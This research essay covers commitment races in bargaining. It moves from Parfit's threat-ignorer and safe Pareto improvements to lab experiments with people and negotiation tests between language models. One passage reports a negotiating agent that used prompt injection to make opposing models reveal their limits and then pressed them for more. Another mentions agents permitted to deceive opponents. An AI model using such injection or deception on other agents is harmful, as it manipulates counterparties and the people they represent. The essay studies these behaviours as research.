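The philosopher Derek Parfit worked through a similar problem in 1984. He imagined people who can see each other's dispositions and who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. Someone in this group benefits from becoming a *threat-fulfiller*, who always carries out his threats, even when doing so is worse for him, because everyone believes him and gives in. Others can protect themselves by becoming *threat-ignorers*, who never give in to threats, even when refusing is worse for them. A threat-fulfiller who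 can see this has no reason to threaten them.

In Parfit's example, a man on a desert island has a bomb and uses it to make another man work as his slave. The slave makes himself a threat-ignorer, and the threats stop. Then the bomber forgets this for a moment and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, and both die.

Parfit thought it was rational for the slave to acquire the disposition, since it was almost certain to free him. He denied that the refusal itself was rational, because it was disastrous for the man who refused and better for no one. A belief can be worth having without being true, so the benefits of believing that one should ignore threats don't show that the belief is true. Schwarz makes much the same distinction between a good choice and a good rule to build into an agent.

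Yudkowsky's rule would make the accident much less likely. If the bomber values his life a million times as much as the coconut, the islander only has to refuse slightly more than once in a million times for the bomber to expect to lose more than he gains by making the threat. The islander would almost always hand over the coconut and live. Parfit's doubt still applies to the rare refusal, which is as bad for everyone as before. A designer can accept that and build an agent that follows the rule anyway, but the rule protects the agent only against opponents who know about it and keep it in mind.

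### Time to take a commitment back

Agents that can't agree on a rule for answering demands may still be able to make clashes rarer or less harmful. In one proposal from the forums, agents would publish their commitments through a shared system such as a public ledger, and each commitment would become binding only after a fixed delay.

Suppose Alice and Bob are driving toward each other and the delay is one minute. If they crash, each loses 100. If only one swerves, that driver loses 20 and the other gains 10.

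1. Alice publishes a commitment to drive straight. A second later, before he has seen hers, Bob publishes the same commitment.
2. During the next minute, both discover the clash.
3. Each submits a final decision in scrambled form, so that neither can use it to put pressure on the other. Bob published second, so he alone may make his decision depend on Alice's. He chooses to withdraw if she doesn't.
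4. Alice decides not to withdraw. When the delays are over, they reveal their decisions, Alice's commitment becomes binding and Bob swerves.

The delay also leaves time to find a deal that is better for both drivers. Bob might offer that, if Alice stops, he will stop too, declare her the braver driver and pay her 1. He would then lose 1 instead of 20, and she would gain 11 instead of 10. This requires an added rule that lets Alice make her decision depend on Bob's later one, because otherwise she won't give up her commitment.

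Alice still gains by publishing first, so agents would still race to publish, but publishing hastily would be less dangerous. Bob could also drive straight regardless, to build a reputation for ruthlessness. An agent could commit itself outside the scheme, so the scheme works only if nearly everyone uses it and finds other ways of committing less convenient or less credible. Like sealed contracts, it can't rule out that the stronger agent simulated the weaker one beforehand.

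### Making a clash less costly

Another approach allows incompatible demands but reduces the damage they cause. The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* describes two sides dividing a pie, each committed to taking 51 percent. Each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49 percent. It then destroys another half a percent of the pie from the other's share for every percent by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 percent, so an overlap of 2 percent destroys 6 percent of the pie. By the same formula, two demands of 60 percent would leave each side with 20 percent.

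In 2013, Yudkowsky suggested that each side prepare a list of fallback offers, each worse for both sides than the one before. If the fair outcome is worth 100 to each, the next offer might give 98 to the side making it and 99 to the other, and the one after that 96 and 98. The two lists eventually meet at an outcome that wastes some value but is better than a fight. Each step down lowers the payoff of the side making the offer more than the other side's, so neither gains by starting from an inflated idea of fairness.

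DiGiovanni objects that a side may not want to take part. He imagines an AI system called Clippy that expects its opponent, Friendly, to back down rather than fight. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly has less to fear from a clash and may demand more, so Clippy opts out. Friendly could promise to demand no more than it would have without the procedure, but Clippy would have to verify what that demand would have been.

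*Safe Pareto improvements* deal with this more systematically. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer called a change to the way agents bargain "safe" if it has this property whatever strategies the agents would otherwise have used. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) uses the example of a friend who must decide which of two games Alice and Bob will play tomorrow. The friend may be able to show that Alice and Bob would do better in one of the games without knowing which of several stable outcomes they would reach.

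Suppose two drivers send representatives to play Chicken for them. They tell the representatives to play exactly as they would if a clash meant a fatal crash, but arrange for a clash to cause only a dented fender. The representatives clash as often as they would have anyway, each clash does less harm, and every other outcome stays the same. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, call such a stand-in a token game. The players play it, and a rule fixed in advance translates the result into an outcome of the real game. They use 350,000 games to evaluate how widely safe Pareto improvements apply.

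A threatened agent can adopt a *surrogate goal*, which is something it didn't care about before, and give in to threats against it as readily as to threats against what it originally valued. If the new threat is easier for the opponent to carry out, the opponent will switch to it. The opponent's demands succeed as often as before, but when one fails, the agent loses only the surrogate.

DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study programs that read each other's code and can renegotiate. Such a program checks whether the other can renegotiate too, and if it can't, acts as it would have anyway. When both can, each makes its usual demand. If the demands clash, both programs propose a less harmful outcome and accept it if their proposals match. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each prefers to use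 such a program, and no player ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. In the earlier table for Chicken, two drivers committed to going straight would get at least 2 each instead of 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that renegotiation can't, in general, guarantee a player more than it would get by giving in completely.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, published an agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026. In its opening example, two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource. Neither can immediately see what the other has done, so both may lock in 60 percent. Each could promise to back down if the demands clash, but the other might exploit that promise by demanding more. A safe Pareto improvement leaves both demands at 60 percent and makes the clash less destructive,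 so the two systems don't have to agree on a fair split or give up any bargaining power.

Reducing the losses from a clash can encourage larger demands, however. Suppose each side in the demand game is sure to get at least what it would have got by giving in. An opponent that demands 9 now gets at least $5 against an agent that demands 5, the same as if it had asked for 5, and gets $9 against an agent that yields. Asking for 9 therefore no longer carries any risk. If both sides reason this way, both ask for 9, and each is guaranteed only $1.

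An agent will therefore join such an arrangement only if joining doesn't lead the other side to raise its demand. The Center is considering two ways to make this precise. The first requires each side's demand to be the same whether or not the other side takes part. The second requires it to be the same whatever each side expected the other to do. The Center hasn't settled which requirement agents would insist on. The parties also have to choose the same improvement when several are available.

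The Center thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements on their own, but it worries that the systems or their developers could accidentally rule these improvements out. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for that case. It also plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, write a case addressed to AI companies, and prepare to hand some of the research to AI systems. It warns that training models to avoid such mistakes could backfire if the training made them delay commitments that safe Pareto improvements need.

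## Laboratory experiments with people

Most of the arguments about stubborn demands depend on how many opponents will give way. Economists have studied this in laboratory games where one person can see another's fixed demand before replying. The player learns the demand from a screen rather than by simulating the opponent, but has the same knowledge that the stronger agent gets from its simulation.

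### Proposers who could look

Poulsen and Tan (2006), in *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game*, studied the take-it-or-leave-it game between a proposer and a responder. The responder set the smallest offer they would accept, and at the same time the proposer decided whether to see that number for free. The proposer then made an offer, which went through if it met the responder's minimum.

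A proposer who wants only money should look at the responder's minimum and offer exactly that, because looking costs nothing and the responder can't react to it. As in the demand game, a responder who expects this asks for nearly everything.

As the experiment went on, more proposers looked at the minimum, and more of them used it to earn as much as possible. But most of those who looked refused to offer more than half. They gave their best response when the minimum was half or less, but when it was higher, both players got nothing. The "firm" policy in the demand game works the same way. A substantial share of proposers chose not to look.

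Free information therefore hurt proposers only a little. In an earlier working paper, Poulsen and Tan (2004) report that the option to look lowered proposers' average earnings and raised responders', both by less than theory predicts. It also increased the money lost to failed bargains.

Poulsen and Tan describe some of the informed proposers as fair in a self-serving way. These proposers offered a fifth to someone willing to take a fifth, although a proposer who simply wanted equal shares would have offered half. They appealed to fairness only when the other player's minimum was above half.

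It is less clear why others didn't look. The responder couldn't see whether they had looked, so ignorance gave them no bargaining advantage. Perhaps they meant to offer half regardless of the minimum and so had no use for the number.

Looking might have cost the proposers more over a longer period. *Information and endogenous first mover advantages in the ultimatum game* (2007) presents a theoretical model in which successful ways of playing spread through a population. Each proposer gains from cheap, reliable information about responders' minimums. But as the information becomes cheaper and more reliable, responders end up with a larger share, so proposers as a group lose.

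People may also acquire more information than is good for them. In the experiment reported in *Ultimatum Offers and the Role of Transparency*, players did not know at first what they would get without a deal. They greatly overvalued information and acquired too much of it. Responders accepted more often when they could see whether the other side had acquired information.

### Responders who could commit

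Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, compared an ordinary ultimatum game with two versions in which the responder could commit to a minimum that the proposer saw before making an offer. They divided 288 students in Jena, Germany, among the three versions. In each version, pairs bargained over 12 euros, and if they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Each student played 16 rounds, with a new partner every time, and the median student earned 11 euros.

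In one of the two versions with commitment, only the responder could commit. Committing to a minimum of 10 euros would leave the proposer with 2, the same as no deal, while a minimum of 9 would leave the proposer one euro better off, as a demand of 9 does in the demand game.

Theory predicts a minimum of 10, or perhaps 9, but no responder chose 10, and the most common choice was an even split. Chlaß and Miettinen estimate the average minimum at about 6.4 euros. They treat a minimum of 6 as lying anywhere from 6 to just under 7, so the average in whole euros was probably close to 6.

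Even these modest commitments paid. Responders who could commit earned 1.24 euros a round more, on average, than responders in an ordinary ultimatum game. By the last round, agreement was also 21 percentage points more likely, and proposers earned about as much as they did in the ordinary game. The responders' gain thus came largely from bargains that would otherwise have failed. The two sides earned about the same. (The paper's conclusion puts the responders ahead, but its results show no significant difference.)

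A liking for equal shares can't fully explain why the responders didn't demand more. Proposers in the ordinary game faced the same choice with the roles reversed, and they asked for more. Seven of them asked for 10 euros or more, 39 times in all. Chlaß and Miettinen suggest that people resent a commitment that takes away their options, so a responder who leaves the proposer some options gets a friendlier reply. Because no responder named a minimum of 10, the experiment can't show how proposers would have replied to one.

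In the other version with commitment, both sides could commit at the same moment, as in a commitment race. Proposers committed even though they had nothing to gain by it, since waiting to see the responder's minimum and then matching it is at least as good. Some pairs' commitments clashed at first, but agreement became about two percentage points more likely with each round, and in the end almost everyone on both sides committed to 5 or 6 euros. They had 16 rounds to learn this, whereas two agents in a commitment race might have only one.

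Chlaß and Miettinen also describe two related experiments on commitment. In Fershtman and Gneezy's experiment, either side could gain by sending a delegate whose incentives the other side could see. Chen and colleagues let responders choose the minimum offer they would accept and a penalty they would pay for accepting less. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was high enough to make backing down unprofitable.

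### Leaders who might be seen

A weaker agent often can't be sure that its opponent will read it. In *From ultimatum to Nash bargaining*, Fischer, Güth and colleagues (2006) tested how this uncertainty affects demands. Sixty people in Berlin, half of them leaders and half followers, played 60 rounds with changing partners. In each round, each pair divided 100 points, worth 50 euro cents.

The leader named a demand, and both players knew the chance that the follower would see it. A follower who saw the demand could accept what was left or refuse it. A follower who didn't see it named a demand too, and both players got nothing if the two demands added up to more than 100.

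Many splits are stable in this game, so Fischer and colleagues predicted demands with a rule called *risk dominance*, which favors the split that is safer when players are unsure which one the other expects. If *w* is the chance that the follower sees the demand, the predicted demand is 100/(2 − *w*), which is 50 if the follower never sees it and 100 if the follower always does.

| Chance of being seen | Predicted demand | Average demand | Refusals by followers who saw it | Clashes when the follower didn't see it |
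| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90.9 | 58.6 | 22% | 43% |
| 70% | 76.9 | 55.7 | 11% | 38% |
| 30% | 58.8 | 50.5 | 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 52.6 | 50.3 | 0% | 7% |

Leaders asked for more when followers were more likely to see the demand, as the theory predicts, but the increase was much smaller than predicted. The largest change came as that likelihood rose from 30 to 70 percent. Against a follower who always gives the best response, demanding 9 out of 10 becomes worthwhile at 5/9, or about 56 percent.

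Followers who saw the demand decided mainly by its size. The offers they refused would have given them 33 points on average. Followers who didn't see the demand mostly insisted on half, even when the leader had expected them to see it and had asked for more than half. This explains the clashes in the first two rows.

The leaders became less greedy with experience. When the chance of being seen was 90 percent, their demands fell by about a tenth of a point per round. The share of leaders who typically asked for 50 whatever the chance of being seen rose from a fifth in the first 20 rounds to more than two fifths in the last 20. Fischer and colleagues write that players "learned and were taught to play fair".

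They found a similar pattern in an earlier market experiment by Güth, Müller and Spiegel, in which followers saw the leading firm's output either exactly or not at all. The leading firm's advantage was greater when followers were more likely to see its output.

### Followers who learned not to look

A stronger agent might avoid its bargaining weakness by refusing to read its opponent, provided the opponent knows it has refused. Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested this with 254 people in Copenhagen, using a demand game over 100 points worth about $3.60. The participants played 15 rounds with randomly chosen partners.

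In one version, the follower first decided whether to see the leader's demand, and the leader learned of this decision before making the demand. Fewer than 40 percent of followers declined to look at first, but more than 85 percent declined by the end. When a follower declined, the leader demanded exactly 50 about nine times out of ten.

In another version, the follower decided in secret whether to look. The leader then has no reason to ask for less, so the follower should look. On average, only 18 percent declined to.

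| Follower's decision | Leader's average demand | Leader earns | Follower earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openly declines to look | 49.6 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Openly looks | 63.3 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| Secretly declines to look | 59.9 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| Secretly looks | 59.9 | 46.6 | 33.7 |

Followers who declined to look earned about 15 points more than those who looked if the leader knew they had declined, and about 12 points less if the leader didn't know. Followers chose whether to look, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of people who made each choice. The result for followers who secretly declined is based on only about 60 decisions.

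The leaders asked for almost 14 points more when the follower openly looked, but they lost as much from clashes as they gained from the higher demands.

Poulsen and Roos also tried a version in which the leader named a number and the follower then decided whether to look at it. About 11 percent declined to look, and in later rounds these followers behaved like those who had decided secretly beforehand. Behavior depended on whether the leader knew about the decision, not on which player acted first.

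The followers seem to have learned mainly from experience, since they were more likely to decline again if declining had paid well before. Learning this way may be harder in a more complicated game. Poulsen and Roos mention an experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann in which two firms each chose when to set their output. Choosing early was the best option whatever the other firm did, but a substantial share of players waited, and this share fell only slowly.

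### Why greedy demands earned so little

Poulsen and Roos also ran a version of their game in which the follower always saw the leader's demand. A follower who wanted only money would have taken whatever was left, but many asked for more, and both players got nothing. Using the share of followers who did this for each demand, we can calculate how much that demand earned the leader on average.

| Leader's demand | Left for the follower | Followers who refused | Leader's average |
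| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 | 35 | 22% | 50.7 |
| 70 | 30 | 32% | 47.6 |
| 75 | 25 | 35% | 48.8 |
| 80 | 20 | 70% | 24.0 |

If followers always accept an even split, asking for 65 instead of 50 earns the leader less than one extra point. The other demands in the table earn less than an even split. A leader who cares only about money therefore has little reason to ask these followers for more than half, so modest demands are not good evidence that leaders are kind.

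The first three refusal rates are close to the 23, 29 and 33 percent that Yudkowsky's rule of probabilistic refusal would require. The followers didn't need to randomize to produce these rates, because some people refuse 30 points and others take them. A leader who doesn't know which kind of follower they face has the same odds as against a single follower who randomizes.

### Dislike of unfairness or strategy?

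A follower might refuse a greedy demand out of anger, or in the hope of better offers later. The second motive makes little sense in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, because no pair met twice. It is possible in Fischer and colleagues' experiment, where each leader met the same six followers about ten times each. But a follower who refused only to get better offers later would have less reason to refuse near the end, and refusals did not become rarer. A clash in one round also had no detectable effect on what the leader asked for in the next. Both findings suggest that followers refused mostly because they disliked the offers themselves.

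That dislike seems to depend on what people know. Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023) gradually removed information from a game based on the ultimatum game. Offers became less generous, yet people were more likely to accept unfair ones.

Followers' decisions about whether to look at the leader's demand are better evidence of strategy. In Poulsen and Roos's experiment, most followers avoided looking only when the leader could see them do so. Followers who just preferred not to know the demand would have avoided it whether or not the leader was watching.

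Refusing cost little in all of these games. A follower in Berlin who turned down 33 points gave up about 17 euro cents, and one in Copenhagen who turned down 20 points gave up about 72 US cents. People might refuse less often if it cost them a month's wages. None of these experiments used Chicken, where a player who refuses to give way suffers a crash instead of missing a small gain. Their refusal rates are therefore a poor guide to how people would treat an opponent known to foresee their move.

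Many of these followers cared about more than their own payoff. A machine that maximizes its payoff would accept the 20 points every time, and a leader who knew this would have reason to demand more than 80.

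## Tests with language models

Only experiments can show whether today's AI systems would take the last dollar. Recent ones use *large language models*, the text-producing programs behind chatbots, which can also bargain on someone's behalf. A direct test needs a stronger model that predicts a weaker one's demand and gives the best response to it. The weaker model must also be informed that the stronger one does this. Nobody seems to have published such a test, though one may exist under another name. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test parts of this setup.

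### Haggling between unequal models

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over 50 real products, from electronics to houses. The buyer knew its budget, the seller knew the wholesale cost, and both knew the retail price. Every model played both roles against every other model and itself, at five budget levels. Each negotiation lasted at most 30 rounds of messages.

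Stronger models got better prices. Zhu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with three weaker models in 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. When a weaker model bought from DeepSeek-R1, it paid 1 to 2 percent more than DeepSeek-R1 paid when it played both sides. Weaker sellers lost more, taking in about 9.5 percent less on average, and the weakest, GPT-3.5, took in 14 percent less. The average price in these deals was around $1.4 million, so the percentages mostly reflect the house sales. Newer models have since overtaken all nine models in the study.

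A market trial with real goods found the same pattern. In December 2025, *Project Deal* (2026) gave 69 Anthropic employees agents that bought and sold their belongings for them. Four runs of the market took place in parallel. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

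Across all 782 deals, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. People didn't seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

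Some employees had told their agents to bargain hard. This had no significant effect on what they paid or on whether their items sold. Aggressive sellers got higher prices, mainly because they had set higher asking prices.

Assertiveness did help in a much larger competition. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues invited 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents and ran about 120,000 negotiations between the agents. Agents with more dominant instructions got better terms when they reached a deal, though they were no more likely to reach one. Every agent used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so the competition didn't test models of unequal strength against each other.

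These results don't contradict the paradox, because none of the experiments gave the stronger side a way to foresee a fixed demand. Zhu and colleagues' agents learned about each other only through their messages, and Anthropic describes no way for an agent to read another's instructions. The weaker agents could also change their offers in every round. A stronger model can be better at this kind of haggling and still write 1 when it foresees that the other side will write 9.

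A seller's firm minimum price was the closest thing to a fixed demand in these experiments. Zhu and colleagues found that some buyers kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum, until the 30 rounds ran out. This was most common among weaker models with low budgets. The lowest budget was below the wholesale cost, so no deal was permissible and the buyer should have walked away. These deadlocks therefore look more like buyers failing to stop than refusing to be exploited.

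### When one side knows more

The agent that claimed the most value in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition was instructed to use *prompt injection*, which hides commands in an ordinary message so that the model receiving it obeys them. The agent made its opponents reveal what they might offer, then pressed them for more whenever they proposed less than that.

Reading its opponents' positions helped this agent because they had not chosen those positions expecting it to find them out, so the third condition for the paradox was missing. However, the trick led opponents to rate the negotiations poorly afterwards, and the agent's ratings were among the worst 4 percent. The agent with the best combined results instead prepared at length before each negotiation and had safeguards to keep its plans from the other side.

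In another experiment, extra knowledge hurt the agent that had it. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of the model Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery and warranty. In some versions, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Each version ran 100 times.

When only the seller had the list, the seller did worse and the buyer did better than when neither had one. The seller's reasoning showed that it understood the buyer's priorities, but it then moved its offers toward them without asking for enough in return.

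This resembles the demand game, but the cause is different. The buyer had not fixed a demand for the seller to foresee. The seller also missed better options that it had, so more bargaining skill could have helped it, though it would not help the machine that writes 1. Cosentino and colleagues tried to help the agents by having them state, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in exchange. Individual offers then looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

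### Programs that read programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, come closer to a situation where one agent can read another's decision procedure. They first tested whether 12 models could understand strategies written as code. Each model saw one of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and had to say whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

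The best model, o4-mini, was correct about 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Accuracy varied widely, and the small model Qwen 2.5 7B scored only 44 percent on the renamed programs when it answered without reasoning first. Models were also less accurate on programs that use random numbers. The question had only two possible answers, so a good score doesn't show that a model could predict an opponent's exact demand.

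In the second part, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for both sides. Each program received the other's code before choosing its moves. After ten rounds of play, both sides could study the opponent's last program and write a new one. They did this ten times in each of ten independent runs. Some agents were told only to maximize their own score, some also had to avoid exploiting the opponent, and others could deceive it.

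The agents that had to avoid exploitation lost only a moderate number of points to the other two types, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time. The agents found that plain reciprocity was hard to exploit and largely stopped writing programs that analyze the opponent's code. Instead, their programs responded to what the opponent had done in earlier rounds.

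The main experiments don't show whether such an agent would exploit a simple fixed program, yield to it or refuse it, because both sides kept rewriting their programs and the same model wrote for both. A fixed opponent would be easy to add. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner use the same payoffs as Press and Dyson, so one side could be the extortionate strategy that claims three times its opponent's gain. A model that always cooperated with this strategy would be yielding, and one that always defected would be refusing. Because the strategy chooses at random, the researchers would also have to check that the model understood it.

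### Working out what the other side will demand

Other researchers have models play relevant games but don't let one side foresee the other's move. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a demand game over 100 tokens and two versions of Chicken, and in all three the players choose at the same time. *CoopEval* (2026) tests six models in one-round social dilemmas, including a trust game, and studies which added mechanisms lead them to cooperate.

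Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, asked models to work out an opponent's demand. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro on four games, one of them a modified demand game over 20 points. A level-0 opponent demands all 20, and an opponent at each higher level plays the best response to the level below. In one condition they gave the model a description of how deeply its opponent reasoned, and in another they gave it only 30 of the opponent's past moves.

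With the description, the models usually found the right reply, even at high levels. Most of their errors came from miscounting the steps rather than miscalculating a best response. They did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's level from its past moves. So these models can predict a move and choose the best response, at least when they know how the opponent reasons.

But the modified payoffs remove the reason to yield. If the demands add up to more than 20, the player with the lower demand still gets 80 percent of what it asked for.

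| Opponent demands | Reply that fits within 20 | It earns | Undercutting by 1 | It earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | 2 | 2 | 17 | 13.6 |
| 12 | 8 | 8 | 11 | 8.8 |
| 11 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 8 |

The best reply to a high demand is now to ask for slightly less than the opponent, which leaves the opponent with nothing. Giving way is the best reply only when the opponent demands 11 or less. The opponents were also formulas, so they could not raise their demands after learning that the model would predict them.

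### Training against a twin

A model's reply to a greedy demand may also depend on which decision theory it follows. Causal decision theory, for example, recommends taking the last dollar once the demand is fixed. A 2026 experiment showed that training can move a model toward this theory.

The researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on 32 one-round dilemmas in which the other player was another copy of the model. In the basic version, each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. For each dilemma, the researchers collected 16 answers at a time, graded each by its average score against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

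This method rewards defection even though two cooperating copies do better than two defecting ones. If 8 of the 16 answers cooperate, each of them is paired with 7 cooperators and 8 defectors and averages −0.07 points. Each defecting answer is paired with 8 cooperators and 7 defectors and averages 1.07. Defecting answers also average more in any other mix, so training shifts the model toward defecting until its answers hardly differ.

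Training took 70 steps. The researchers then asked the model 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, and its answer was causal decision theory 3.4 times as often as before the training.

They also used 130 questions about attitudes from a dataset of Newcomb-like problems that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. These questions separate causal decision theory from *evidential decision theory*, which prefers the action that would be the best news about the outcome and so favors cooperating with a twin. The model switched from the evidential answer to the causal one on 24 questions and the other way on 2, a net loss of about a third of its purely evidential answers.

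The size of the effect depended on the question. When a question mentioned that LessWrong users typically favor one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, the share of causal answers rose from 12 to 25 percent. After training, the model answered that cooperating with a twin is irrational in 18 of 20 trials, up from none, but it never answered that LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in the same dilemma.

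The researchers stress that they showed only that such an effect is possible. They studied one model and chose a simple set-up to make the effect easy to observe. They think developers are very unlikely to train on dilemmas this close to the twin case, and that other training might easily reverse the change.

One reader who favors functional decision theory thought that it should probably recommend defecting in this setting too. In some of the dilemmas, a lone defector gets 10 points instead of 2, which makes cooperation a poor choice even for an agent that chooses for both copies. If each copy independently cooperates with probability one half, each averages 2.5 points, compared with 1 if both always cooperate. Learning not to cooperate in such a case is therefore not clear evidence of causal reasoning.

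When the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory they preferred, both chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. But the experiment didn't include bargaining, and a model's stated preference may not predict how it would respond to an opponent that writes 9. The machine in Soares and Fallenstein's story still writes 1, even though it follows updateless decision theory, a close relative of functional decision theory.

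### A direct test

A direct test could use the original demand game. The weaker player could be a small model with public weights, run without random sampling so that the same instructions nearly always produce the same number. The stronger model would get those instructions and a tool for running the weaker one. Each model would be told to earn as many points as possible in a single game and would have no memory of earlier games.

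1. The researchers first check that the stronger model can predict the weaker one's number, and that it is right well over 56 percent of the time.
2. They then pit the stronger model against one-line programs that always demand 6, 7, 8 or 9, and record how often it takes what is left. If it yields to more than 5/9 of the demands for 9, demanding 9 beats an even split.
3. Finally, the two models play each other in four versions, which vary whether the stronger model can run the weaker one and what the weaker one hears about this.

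If the stronger model always gives its best response to what it foresees, and both models otherwise settle on 5, the results should look like this:

| Stronger model can run the weaker one | Weaker model believes it can | Weaker writes | Stronger writes | Weaker gets | Stronger gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Yes | No | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Yes | Yes | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
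| No | Yes | 9 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows matter most. The stronger model has the same ability in both, so if it earns less in the third, the loss comes from what the weaker model knows. If the stronger model refuses greedy demands, as many people do in laboratory experiments, the third row would show clashes. In a longer version of the test, the weaker model could see the results of past meetings and revise its demand. Its demands should climb toward 9 against a model that yields and fall back to 5 against one that refuses.

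About 400 games in each version would measure the rate of yielding to within 5 percentage points. The games should use many wordings, because 400 repetitions of one prompt would mostly measure the effect of that prompt. Unfamiliar stories and payoffs would also help, since the standard games are probably in the models' training data. Zhang and Sarkar modified their games because of this concern. Repeating the test with two equally strong models would show whether the difference in strength matters once one side can run the other.

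The researchers should also run the test before and after training the stronger model on its scores, because a model that refuses a demand of 9 at first may learn to accept it. If every answer in a training group faces the same fixed demand of 9, an answer of 1 earns a point and every other answer earns nothing, so the method used on Kimi K2.6 would teach the model to yield.
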